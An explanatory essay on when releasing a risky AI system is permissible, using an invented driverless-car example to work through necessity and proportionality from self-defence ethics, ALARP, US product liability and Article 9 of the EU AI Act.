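# Releasing an AI system that may cause unjustified harm when no safer alternative exists

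## The question and the argument for release

Some AI systems will hurt people who have done nothing to deserve it, even after their makers have taken every reasonable precaution. A driverless car can run down a pedestrian. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one, can strike civilians, and a general-purpose AI model can help a user injure a stranger. Medicines, bridges and ordinary cars also kill some people, and most societies permit them anyway, on conditions that ethicists and lawyers have tried to spell out. The question is whether those conditions also permit releasing a dangerous AI system when nothing less dangerous would do the same job. Release means making a system available for use outside testing, whether to everyone or to a limited group.

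In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, 60 of them vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians. A developer has an AI driver ready that would kill 35 people a year if it took over all the driving, or 27 if its speed were capped. The developer also expects to finish a better version in a year's time, and that version would kill 15 people a year. These figures are invented and stay the same for every argument.

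| Driver | Occupants killed per year | Pedestrians killed per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| AI driver, ready now | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| AI driver with a speed cap | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Better version, ready in a year | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Compared with human driving, which would continue without the release, the AI driver saves 65 lives a year. Deaths among vehicle occupants fall by five sixths, but pedestrian deaths fall by only three eighths, so pedestrians' share of all deaths rises from 40% to about 71%. The cap saves eight more lives overall, although two more occupants die with it. Either version will kill some pedestrians, and someone will have decided to release it.

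### Risk, rights and liability

Residual risk is the chance and severity of harm that remain after the developer has applied the safety measures. The draft European law examined in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called for residual risks from high-risk systems to be reduced or eliminated "as far as possible". Analysts often multiply chance by severity, and the product (the expected number of deaths, say) is the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). But the product doesn't show how many people could die at once. A one-in-1,000 chance that one person dies comes out worse than a one-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die (0.001 expected deaths against 0.0005), yet a cautious person could reasonably prefer to run the first risk. This omission hardly matters for the AI driver, which causes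 many deaths, one or two at a time, but it matters a good deal for a system that might fail once and kill thousands.

A risky instrument is a tool that serves a legitimate purpose but sometimes harms people it should not. The term is purely descriptive and applies to a great many technologies. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that any complex, hazardous technology can cause harm that its designers and operators did not intend.

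Whether a harm wrongs anyone depends on the rights of the person who suffers it. A person is liable to a harm when, through her own conduct, she has lost the right not to suffer it. In the standard case, a man is trying to murder someone who can stop him only by killing him. The attacker has no standing to complain, and nobody owes him compensation. Some philosophers hold instead that the attacker never had a right against being killed in those circumstances, so he had no such right to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) sets out the competing views. A pedestrian on a crossing has done nothing to make her liable to being run over.

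Harm is unjustified when the person harmed has a right not to suffer it and nothing in the particular case justifies it. If the AI driver can avoid hitting five people only by swerving into one, the swerve might be justified as the lesser evil, even though that one person is not liable to be harmed. But if the software mistakes a woman in a dark coat for a shadow and the car kills her, her death benefits nobody and is unjustified. In this example, nearly all of the city's 25 pedestrian deaths are like hers.

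A right can be justifiably overridden and still exist. Simpson and Müller (2016), who defend some autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Judith Jarvis Thomson's terms for this. Someone who overrides a right with justification infringes it, and someone who overrides it without justification violates it. In the usual example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a passer-by diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one workman. If diverting it is permissible, she infringes the workman's right but does not violate it. Because he keeps that right, she needs more than a bare surplus of good over harm to justify what she does, and many people think that somebody owes compensation for his death. McMahan (2016), in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, applies the same standard to a defender who could save himself only by an act that would also kill a bystander. The defender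 may not do it, because one death is not, on the face of it, substantially less bad than another.

The trolley case is an imperfect analogy for the AI driver. Diverting the trolley saves the five, whereas driving into the woman in the dark coat saves no one. If there is a justification, it attaches to the earlier decision to release a system that would sometimes do such things. Simpson and Müller allow for this. On their account, a killing by a properly built and properly used system can be tragic and transgress the victim's right, yet still be an infringement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence, Jonathan Quong goes further about careful human driving, holding that the practice is so beneficial overall that nobody has a right that others refrain from it. If the same were true of the AI driver, pedestrians would have no right against a careful release.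 The infringement account seems to fit better with the common thought that somebody owes the woman's family something.

### Permissible, excusable, lawful

To call a release permissible is to say that the developer does no wrong in making it. A wrong act can still be excusable, if the agent was under duress, for instance, or could not have known better, and whether the act is lawful is a further matter. An engineer whom Simpson and Müller describe shows how the three come apart. She builds a bridge to the legal standard. That standard is laxer than morality requires, and she cannot be expected to know it. Then the bridge falls down. What she did was lawful. It fell short of what morality requires, but her ignorance excuses her, and Simpson and Müller find it plausible that the moral responsibility then lies with the public. (Her ignorance, note, concerned what morality demands of bridges.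 She made no mistake about the steel.)

Someone can also be legally liable without having done anything morally wrong. Simpson and Müller give the example of the antimalarial drug mefloquine, which makes some patients hallucinate. Its maker may be right to sell it, because the drug does enough good overall, and may still owe those patients compensation. So having to pay damages does not show that a developer did wrong, and neither its compliance record nor the good faith of its staff is enough to show that the release was permissible.

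The argument for release also has to show only that the developer may release the AI driver, not that it must. Release might seem required because 65 lives a year are at stake. The philosopher Helen Frowe defends a similar requirement in the trolley case, where she argues that a rescuer must kill one person if doing so is the lesser evil and requires little sacrifice from the rescuer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people who have considered the question disagree, on the ground that morality cannot compel a bystander to kill.

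### Judging by the evidence

A developer has to decide whether to release a system before anyone knows how it will behave in use, and the outcome does not settle whether the decision was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a single, very heavy transport unless someone reinforces it first. Those in charge decide not to reinforce it, and the bridge holds, but hardly anyone believes they decided rightly. Similarly, a bad outcome does not make a decision wrong. A careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through no fault of hers did nothing wrong, relative to her evidence, in setting out that morning.

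Single outcomes are an especially poor guide to a risky instrument. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucinations do not show whether mefloquine is as safe as it ought to be. Only the rate across many patients shows that. If the AI driver's fatal crashes are independent of one another and the true average is 35 deaths a year, the yearly count will usually fall between 23 and 47 by chance alone. So 45 deaths in the first year would not show that the release was wrong, and 25 would not vindicate a developer that had skipped the tests. If the evidence for 35 had been good, even 80 deaths would not make the original decision wrong in retrospect, but they would be strong new evidence about the system's safety, and whether to keep it on the road would be a new decision.

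The relevant evidence is what was available at the time, including what reasonable testing would have found. A developer that avoids an obvious test is not excused by its ignorance of what the test would have shown. The same standard determines which alternatives count. If a man under attack could have escaped through a hidden trapdoor but had no reason to suspect it was there, the trapdoor does not make his use of force unnecessary. Likewise, a safer design does not count against a release if nobody had any reason to think of it beforehand.

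Some philosophers reject this standard. In much of the literature on self-defence, what is permissible depends on all the facts, known or unknown. Steinhoff, in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, disputes Frowe's claim that such a standard cannot guide action. On a fact-based standard, a developer who releases a system on excellent evidence acts wrongly, but has an excuse, if the system turns out to be far deadlier than anyone could have known. That may well affect what the victims can demand afterwards, but it matters less to a developer who is still deciding, since she cannot consult facts that nobody knows.

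### Five premises

The argument for release can now be put in order.

1. No available option serves the purpose at lower risk without unreasonable cost.
2. The good that the developer can expect from the release is large enough to justify the harm it risks.
3. The developer can justify the risk to each person exposed to it.
4. The developer has adequate evidence for premises 1 to 3.
5. It is appropriate to judge the system as an instrument, by the standards that apply to medicines, bridges and cars.

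Therefore, the release is permissible.

The first premise is the necessity condition and the second is the proportionality condition. Both names come from the ethics of self-defence and war.

Each premise has opponents. In the case of the AI driver, they can dispute the first by pointing to the speed cap or to the better version due in a year. Critics of the second can say that the usual tally of benefits leaves something out. Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, argues that AI weapons might cause fewer unjust harms per incident and yet raise the overall risk of political violence. Opponents of the third say that pedestrians carry a risk from which passengers draw most of the benefit. Those who doubt the fourth think that nobody can know a figure like 35 until the system has driven on real streets for a long time. Opponents of the fifth say that a machine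 that selects its own actions is no longer just a tool, perhaps because nobody is then responsible for what it does.

Premise 3 differs from premise 2 because it concerns individual people rather than totals, and a good total can include a bad deal for someone. Robert Nozick asked how probable a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates a person's rights. A threshold of zero is unworkable, because nobody could then drive through a town where anyone else lived. Nozick could not find a credible threshold above zero either. The tradition of rights he was working in holds that stealing even a single pin violates its owner's rights. It therefore sets no minimum size for harms, and it has no obvious reason to set a minimum for probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, drawing on Sven Ove Hansson's work, proposes that each person has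 a right against exposure to risk, but that others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Premise 3 requires the developer to show each pedestrian that roughly this condition is met.

Premise 4 is also needed, even though the whole argument already relies on evidence, because it covers whether that evidence is strong enough to act on. Suppose a developer has one week of test data and a best guess of 35 deaths. The first three premises might all be true on that guess, but the guess could still be far too unreliable to justify risking people's lives.

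The five premises may also not be enough to establish the conclusion. Simpson and Müller propose two conditions on the level of risk that autonomous weapons pose to non-combatants, but they claim only that these are necessary for just use. They list several considerations that might still rule the weapons out, such as that a state which owns them may go to war too readily. To meet such worries, premise 2 has to cover every foreseeable effect of the release, including how people behave once they have the system. If it covers only crashes, for example, or civilian deaths per strike, the conclusion does not follow.

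### Why "there is nothing safer" is not enough

Premise 1 is not a complete defence on its own, though it can sound like one. A novelty lamp that glows in one particular shade of green could meet it. Say the gas that produces the colour sometimes leaks and kills three people a year, including neighbours who never bought a lamp. Chemists have looked hard for a substitute, but no other gas gives that green. Premise 1 is then true of the lamp, because no available option serves the purpose at lower risk, yet selling the lamp is plainly wrong.

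This is because premise 1 compares only ways of achieving a given purpose. Going without the lamp would not achieve that shade of green, so it doesn't count as an alternative, even though it is the most obvious one. Only premise 2 requires weighing the purpose itself against three lives, and the lamp fails that test.

"Nothing safer" sounds more persuasive for the AI driver than for the lamp because people in the city will travel whether or not the developer releases anything. Human driving serves the same purpose, so it is included in the ranking, and it kills 100 people. If nothing in the ranking is safer than the AI driver, more people would die if the developer held it back. If the seller holds the lamp back, nobody dies, though some people go without a colour. How far the absence of a safer alternative supports a release therefore depends heavily on what people would do without the product,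 which is much less clear for many AI systems than for cars.

A self-defence case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resembles that of the lamp. Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can prevent the slap only by killing Angela with a flamethrower. Victoria must put up with the slap even though she has no gentler way to prevent it. Angela is also in the wrong and liable to some defensive force. Anyone who endangers the lamp-seller's neighbours or the city's pedestrians needs a much stronger justification than Victoria would, because those people are not liable to any force.

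American consumer law treats the lack of a safer version as part of the case against a product. Under the U.S. Code's *Banned hazardous products* section, the federal product safety commission can ban a product only if it finds that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury and that no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public from that risk. If a feasible standard would make the product safe enough, the commission cannot use this power.

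Courts have sometimes reached a similar result in suits for damages. LexPlug's *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp*, a brief of a 1983 New Jersey case about a swimming pool, explains that a jury may find a design defective because its dangers outweigh its usefulness, even if no one could have made the product more safely. Many American courts instead expect the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. In those courts, the lack of a safer alternative can be a good defence to a claim for damages, but that is not a reason to think the sale was permissible.

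## When there is no less dangerous alternative

The lamp-seller can truthfully say that no safer gas gives that shade of green. To make a similar claim, the developer of the AI driver has to know which other options count as alternatives, how much worse at the job a safer option can be and still count, and how much it can cost before she may reject it. Philosophers writing about self-defence have done most of the work on comparing options, and lawyers and safety engineers have done most of it on cost.

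### The least harmful effective means

The simplest version of the necessity condition requires a person to choose the least harmful means that would work. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) starts from a case that fits this version. A defender can stop an attacker from killing him only by killing her or breaking her leg. He must break her leg, because either act would save him and killing her would do more harm for no benefit.

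The case is easy because both options are sure to succeed. Suppose instead that the defender has a 0.9 chance of surviving if he shoots the attacker dead, and a 0.5 chance if he disarms her, which would only break one of her ribs. The simple condition requires him to disarm her, because that could work and does less harm. It would require this even if disarming her gave him only a 0.1 chance of surviving. As Lazar points out, the condition gives no weight to the defender's interests so long as he has some chance of survival.

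A developer who followed the simple condition would reach a similar result. She could put the AI driver in one of every hundred cars. If deaths are proportional to the amount of driving, it would kill about one person every three years and save about two. If we count only the deaths that the AI driver causes, almost no release that saves anyone could be less harmful. But more than 99 people a year would still die on the city's roads.

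One repair is to set a minimum chance of success and compare only the options that reach it, but any particular minimum looks arbitrary. Another is to let the defender seek the best chance of survival that proportionality allows, and then require the least harmful way of getting that chance. The law of armed conflict has roughly this structure. Commanders may attack only targets for which the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and among targets that offer a similar advantage they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Lazar objects that if disarming the attacker had a 0.85 chance of success, this rule would still let the defender kill her to raise that chance by five percentage points. Comparing options with "similar" rather than "equal" chances leaves the same problem at the cutoff for similarity, where a slightly better chance could still justify much more harm.

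McMahan (2016) reaches much the same conclusion in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, a chapter on the conduct of war. His cases have innocent victims, which makes them closer to the case of the AI driver. In one, soldiers with a just cause can use a method that is certain to save 100 civilians but kills one bystander, or a method that has an 80% chance of saving them and kills no bystander. The simple condition requires the second method, even though 20 of the civilians would die on average. McMahan thinks the bystander's death is necessary because the first method is much more likely to succeed.

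McMahan then reverses the case. One method has a 99% chance of saving the 100 civilians and kills ten of the soldiers attacking them. The other is certain to save them, harms no soldiers and kills two bystanders. A rule of always choosing the method most likely to succeed would require the second. McMahan finds this clearly wrong, even though the first method kills more people and does so intentionally, because the bystanders are not liable to any harm and the second method raises the chance of success by only one percentage point. Morality can therefore require the safer option even when it is slightly less likely to succeed.

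### Comparing options in pairs

Lazar's own definition of necessity has no thresholds. A defensive harm is necessary if and only if, for each less harmful alternative, a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would judge that the added protection for the people under threat justifies the added risk of morally weighted harm.

Cases like the hidden trapdoor are the reason for mentioning a reasonable agent. Lazar adds that whenever a defender can shoot an attacker dead, a shot at some exact spot and angle would almost always have disabled her without killing her. If the mere existence of such a shot made killing her unnecessary, lethal defence would almost never be permissible. The same argument applies to software. For nearly every death that the AI driver causes, some change to its code would have prevented it, but nobody knew which change. If those unknown changes counted as alternatives,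 nobody could ever satisfy premise 1.

The definition refers to risk because the judgment should not depend on luck, just as it did not for the unreinforced bridge. In another of Lazar's cases, a defender throws a grenade at an attacker who is standing next to a bystander, although a rifle shot would have stopped the attacker. Throwing the grenade is unnecessary even though, by chance, the attacker's body blocks the blast and the attacker and bystander both survive.

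Weighting harm morally means that the same injury can count for more or less depending on who suffers it. Say the defender can shoot the attacker in the arm or the leg with equal chances of success, but a shot at the leg might hit a bystander. He must aim at the arm, even if that hurts the attacker more than a shot at the leg would hurt the attacker and the bystander together. This requirement is separate from proportionality. If the defender were also protecting nine other people, some harm to the bystander might well be proportionate, but it would still be unnecessary as long as the shot at the arm worked just as well. Nobody on the city's roads is liable to be killed, so no one's death counts for less in the way the attacker's injury does. Harm to pedestrians should arguably get extra weight, since the occupants chose to get in.

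Lazar illustrates the comparison by writing each option as two numbers, the weighted harm it inflicts and the weighted harm it averts. An option scored [11, 10] is unnecessary when [10, 10] is available, because it inflicts one more unit of harm without averting any more. An option scored [15, 14] is also unnecessary, because it inflicts five more units than [10, 10] but averts only four more, so one of those five units achieves nothing.

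On Lazar's account, more than one option can meet the necessity requirement. If the better chance of survival justifies shooting the attacker, the defender may shoot her, but he may also choose the gentler, less effective option of disarming her and accept more danger himself. McMahan is stricter, holding that necessity requires the morally best of the proportionate options, leaving aside burdens on the agent. The two accounts could differ on a developer who puts the AI driver in only half the city's cars. She would cause 17.5 deaths a year instead of 35, and human drivers would go on causing 50 that she could have prevented. She may stop there on Lazar's account, but probably not on McMahan's unless going further would be a considerable burden to her.

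Lazar and McMahan also disagree about whether the necessity test should compare an act with doing nothing. Lazar counts inaction as one of the alternatives, so any harm that passes his test must also be proportionate, and the green lamp would fail it. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, keeps necessity and proportionality apart, as premises 1 and 2 do, and leaves the comparison with inaction to proportionality. Keeping them apart has a practical advantage, because a developer who fails premise 1 should switch to the safer option, whereas one who passes premise 1 but fails premise 2 should give up the project.

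### The options open to a developer

McMahan counts negotiation and retreat, as well as other ways of fighting, as alternatives to a defensive act. Similarly, a developer's alternatives include more than other versions of her product, and she has at least six kinds of option to compare.

- She can decide not to release the system, in which case people in the city go on driving themselves.
- She can wait and release a better version later.
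- She can restrict access. The AI driver could run only on motorways, or only in taxis that the developer maintains herself. A model that might help someone make a weapon could go only to laboratories that she has vetted.
- She can release a system that does less, such as a car with a speed cap or a model that gives advice but cannot act on a computer.
- She can leave the system's abilities alone and add safeguards, such as a remote operator who can stop the car or a filter that blocks some of a model's answers.
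- She can drop AI and serve the purpose with something else. Raised crossings and automatic brakes in ordinary cars both save pedestrians, and an ordinary search engine already answers many of the questions that people put to a chatbot.

The developer can also combine the options. For example, it could release a capped car to taxi firms for a year and use the crash records to decide what to do next. This combination may be safer than any single option, so rejecting the six one by one does not show that nothing safer exists.

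The available options depend on who is choosing. The city council can lay a tramway or lower the speed limit for human drivers, but the developer cannot, so Premise 1 might be true for the developer and false for the council. If the council has to license the release, it seems right to use the council's options, because it is deciding what risks the city's residents will face, not how one company should spend its budget. The developer can fairly reply that a tramway won't save anyone if nobody intends to build it. An option counts only if somebody would carry it out. For the same reason, the baseline depends on what rivals would do during a delay.

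### How to describe the purpose

An option is an alternative only if it serves the purpose, and the developer usually gets to say what the purpose is. If she describes it in enough detail, she can rule out every safer alternative to any product. Suppose she describes the purpose of a self-driving car as "carrying passengers at 50 km/h, from this month, with no human at the wheel". This excludes a car with a lower speed cap, because it cannot reach 50, and the better version, because it will not exist this month. It also excludes human driving and trams.

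The same thing can happen less obviously with weapons and AI models. If the purpose of an autonomous weapon is to attack without a communications link, a weapon that a human operates over a link can't serve that purpose. Likewise, if the purpose of a model is to be the most capable one on the market, a less capable model can't serve it.

A sensible rule is to describe the purpose by the good that is supposed to justify the harm. If the case for the AI driver under premise 2 is that it saves lives and gets people around the city, then anything else that does both is an alternative under premise 1. The developer may insist that speed is also part of the purpose, which would rule out the cap as an alternative, but she then has to argue under premise 2 that speed is worth eight lives a year.

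Comparing options in pairs removes much of the temptation to describe the purpose narrowly. On Lazar's account, a safer option does not have to serve the purpose equally well, so a narrow description of the purpose no longer excludes the capped car. Under that description, the capped car is only somewhat less effective, and the developer still has to explain why the difference justifies the additional deaths.

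A purpose can also be too broad. If the purpose were "saving lives", the developer would have to compare the AI driver with spending the same money on vaccines or clean water. McMahan discusses a state that can afford either to prevent 10,000 wrongful killings by going to war or to save 100,000 people by eradicating a disease, but not both. He thinks the war might be wrong for this reason, but he does not call it unnecessary, because necessity is a comparison between means to the same end. Likewise, the option of funding vaccines bears on whether the developer is spending her money well, but it does not show that the AI driver is needlessly dangerous.

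### The driving example over five years

Comparing the two AI drivers over a single year can mislead because it leaves out the deaths that occur while the developer waits. The better version kills 15 people a year and the one that is ready now kills 35, but human drivers kill 100 people during the wait. The options look different over five years, assuming that the better version arrives on time and that each AI driver takes over all the driving as soon as the developer releases it.

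| Option | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Release now, never upgrade | 50 | 125 | 175 |
| Wait a year for the better version | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Release with the cap, never upgrade | 60 | 75 | 135 |
| Release now, upgrade after a year | 30 | 65 | 95 |
| Release with the cap, upgrade after a year | 32 | 55 | 87 |

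Waiting is better than the uncapped release only if releasing now is very likely to prevent the upgrade. This could happen if the company's engineers spend the year keeping the first fleet running, or if owners refuse to replace cars that still work. If releasing now has a probability *p* of preventing the upgrade, the expected number of deaths is 95 + 80*p*, which exceeds the 160 expected from waiting only when *p* is above about 81%.

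The case for waiting also depends on when the better version arrives. If it takes 14 months instead of 12, the advantage over releasing now and never upgrading nearly disappears, and any further delay reverses it. Software projects often slip by more than two months. On the other hand, the five-year cutoff is arbitrary. If release does block the upgrade, waiting pulls ahead after about four and a quarter years and its lead grows by 20 lives a year after that, so someone who expects a bad design to stay on the roads for decades has a good reason to wait.

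The capped car does better still. Even if its release is certain to block the upgrade, it kills 135 people over the five years, against 160 if the developer waits. Fewer occupants die and fewer pedestrians die, so giving one group extra weight can't change the result. (Waiting would overtake it after about seven years.)

That leaves the two options that include an upgrade. They differ only in the first year, when the cap saves ten pedestrians but causes two occupants' deaths. The uncapped car is safer only if an occupant's death is more than five times as bad as a pedestrian's, which nobody would defend. The uncapped release therefore fails premise 1 unless the cap comes at an unreasonable cost.

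The table gives equal weight to deaths that the AI driver causes and deaths that human drivers cause and the developer could have prevented. The ethics of self-defence usually distinguishes between harm inflicted and harm averted. Compared with waiting, releasing the uncapped car now and upgrading it adds 35 deaths caused by the AI driver and prevents 100 caused by human drivers. If causing a death counts for more than failing to prevent one, the advantage of releasing now shrinks, and it disappears if causing a death counts nearly three times as much. How much more it should count is a question of proportionality. The weighting doesn't affect the comparison between the capped and uncapped cars, because the AI driver causes all the deaths being compared.

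### What counts as an unreasonable cost

The cap makes every journey slower. The law rarely requires the lowest risk that is technologically feasible, whatever the drawbacks, though some people exposed to the AI driver may demand it. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino use speed limits to explain why. Lowering the limit always prevents some deaths but makes cars less useful, so no country makes everyone drive at 5 km/h.

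The English Court of Appeal set out the best-known test in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported part of a mine roadway gave way. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and can leave out the precaution only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost the case. British health and safety law still relies on this idea, which engineers call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

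Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let an owner refuse any precaution that costs even slightly more than it is worth. The Edwards test gives more weight to safety and leaves the burden of proof on the owner.

Suppose that the speed cap adds 16 million hours a year to travellers' journeys, roughly three minutes a day for each of the city's 800,000 residents. Suppose also that the city's planners value an hour at $15 and a life saved at $10 million. These figures, like the death figures, are invented. The lost time is then worth $240 million a year, and the eight lives saved are worth $80 million. The cap fails a plain cost-benefit test, because its cost is three times its benefit. Under the Edwards test, the answer depends on whether three to one is a gross disproportion. If a regulator sets the limit at two to one, the developer may leave the cap off. If the limit is ten to one, she must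 fit it, as she would at any cost up to $800 million a year.

Edwards does not set a ratio, and British regulators generally expect a higher one where the risk is greater, so there is plenty of room for judgement. Moral weights can also change the result. If a pedestrian's death counts double, saving ten pedestrians and losing two occupants counts as a net saving of 18 lives. The benefit rises to $180 million, and the cap costs only a third more than that, which would be hard to call grossly disproportionate.

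A precaution can also be so unpopular that it leads to more deaths. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote guidance on medical devices from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under which a safety measure may be impracticable if it would make a device too expensive and therefore unavailable. The guidance also warns manufacturers not to use economics as an excuse for unnecessary risk. In the city, if the cap annoyed people so much that humans went back to doing more than about 11% of the driving, more people would die than if everyone used the uncapped car. A developer who makes this argument needs evidence of how people would behave, since a company that simply wanted to sell more cars would make the same argument.

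Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that courts applying the common law of negligence consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precaution costs, and how far it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Courts rarely quantify these factors. They generally aim to avoid an obvious mismatch in either direction, so a developer can in principle take too much care as well as too little. Negligence law does not favour precaution in the way Edwards does, and a court that accepted the figures above might well let her leave off the cap.

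### Safer designs in American product law

The American Law Institute, a private US body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements. They are not statutes, but courts often follow them. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The decisions that require an injured person to point to a safer design are based on this rule.

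A pedestrian injured by the uncapped AI driver would point to the existing cap as a safer alternative. The developer would reply that capped cars are slower and that customers want the choice. Both points are relevant, because a court deciding whether an alternative is reasonable can consider its cost, its effect on how well the product works, and the range of products left to consumers.

The pedestrian would have much more trouble relying on the version due in a year, since an alternative design must have been feasible when the product was sold. Keeping the car off the market isn't a different design either. The rule therefore tests only part of premise 1, because it covers the speed cap and some safeguards but mostly leaves out delay and non-release. The Restatement discusses a possible exception for products with so little use and so much danger that their design is manifestly unreasonable,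 and illustrates it with a novelty exploding cigar. The green lamp would be a good candidate for this exception.

The older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) discusses "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody can make safe with present knowledge. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injury. Doctors were fully justified in using it because untreated rabies kills. A seller of such a product avoids strict liability (liability without fault) if the product is properly prepared and comes with a proper warning, but a careless seller can still be liable.

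This is probably the closest American law comes to accepting "there is nothing safer" as a defence, but it fits the AI driver badly. The speed cap shows that the developer could have made the car safer. The defence also depends heavily on the warning, which lets a doctor and patient decide whether to take the risk. A notice inside the car can give a passenger that choice, but not the woman in the dark coat.

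### Article 9 of the EU's AI Act

European lawmakers have tried to write a condition of this kind for AI. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, add controls where appropriate for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give information and sometimes training to those who will use the system. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

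The article would apply directly to few of the systems that most clearly raise the question. The EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle rules, and the Act excludes systems built solely for military use and covers general-purpose models in their own chapter. The article is still the most detailed legal attempt to define how much safer providers must make an AI system before they may stop improving it.

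These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for many stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. The preamble to the amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that late technical standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected. Providers will probably rely on those standards to learn what "acceptable" means in practice.

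The dispute about the wording began with the Commission's 2021 draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino traced the phrase to EU rules on medical devices. Those rules define it as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the draft left the definition out. In 2010, the Commission had objected to a medical device standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. Later guidance excluded economic considerations.

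Manufacturers were unsure when they could stop reducing risk. The bodies that certify medical devices reported uncertainty about how much reduction was enough, and some consultants advised companies to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that the strict wording encouraged people to hide trade-offs they were making anyway. They argued that an AI developer can always add another safeguard, so a duty to do everything possible has no natural end. They preferred the European Parliament's version, under which the remaining risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

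The final text is a compromise that includes the Parliament's "technically feasible" but not its "reasonably". Another paragraph limits the article to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, which allows cost to be considered again. Read literally, that paragraph might also exclude risks that no reasonable measure can reduce, so that a provider could escape the duty because nothing safer was possible. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, since the article also requires the overall remaining risk to be acceptable.

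Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final text as a version of ALARP, requiring providers to keep reducing risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. He argues that "as far as possible", which still appears in the Act's provision on systems that keep learning after release, sets the same standard.

His reading is workable and has some support in the references to reasonable mitigation and to "an appropriate balance" between measures. But Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, and Teichmann's source for ALARP is an article on investment risk. Equating the two phrases is harder to defend. The decision in Edwards depended on the difference between what is physically possible and what is reasonably practicable, and the Commission insisted on a similar difference for medical devices. Teichmann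 also explains "as far as possible" as "in line with technical possibility", which is the stricter idea. Until a court or an official standard settles the point, a cautious provider has to allow for the possibility that cost does not justify rejecting a safer design that is technically feasible.

If Article 9 did cover the AI driver, the readings would give different answers about the cap. Fitting the cap is technically feasible, so on the strict reading the developer must fit it, and she then faces the same question about a lower cap. On Teichmann's reading, she may be able to leave it off if its cost is at least several times its benefit. On either reading, the cap alone is not enough, because the remaining overall risk must still be acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make the same point about medical devices. A manufacturer that has reduced the risks as far as it can may still have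 to keep its product off the market because the benefits are too small.

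## When the expected good is large enough

The green lamp is a product of that kind, since nothing safer gives its colour and the colour isn't worth three deaths a year. The philosopher Thomas Hurka (2005) gives a more serious example in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*. When Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause for fighting them, but most people think it would have been terribly wrong to do so and risk a worldwide nuclear war. If only war could have driven the troops out, it would have been necessary for that purpose but still disproportionate.

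The 1991 Gulf War could have failed in the opposite way. Even if freeing Kuwait justified the deaths the war caused, the war was unnecessary if diplomats could have got the Iraqi army to leave. Releasing the uncapped AI driver may also be unnecessary, because the capped version saves more lives, even though the 65 lives the uncapped version saves each year might well make its release proportionate.

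### Narrow and wide proportionality

In 1984 Bernhard Goetz shot four panhandlers in a New York subway car. McMahan judges the shooting disproportionate in two senses. It violated narrow proportionality, which limits how much harm may be done to people who are liable to some harm, because Goetz did the four men far more harm than any threat from them could have made them liable to. It also violated wide proportionality, which limits how much harm may be done to people who are not liable to it, because he endangered the other passengers, who were trapped in the car and had threatened nobody.

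The wide limit is much stricter. A rescuer may kill a torturer if that is the only way to stop the torture, even though death is a worse harm than the torture would have been. She may not kill a bystander for the same purpose. To harm a bystander, she needs what philosophers call a lesser-evil justification, which means that the harm must be necessary to prevent a substantially greater harm to other people who are not liable either. (The name is misleading, because preventing a slightly greater harm is not enough.)

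An act that fails the wide test cannot be justified, whereas one that fails the narrow test may still be. Suppose an attacker is liable only to a broken arm, but a defender must also break his leg to save several lives. The broken leg exceeds what the attacker is liable to, but she can justify it as the lesser evil. An act that fails the wide test can't be justified this way, because failing that test means the lesser-evil justification has failed.

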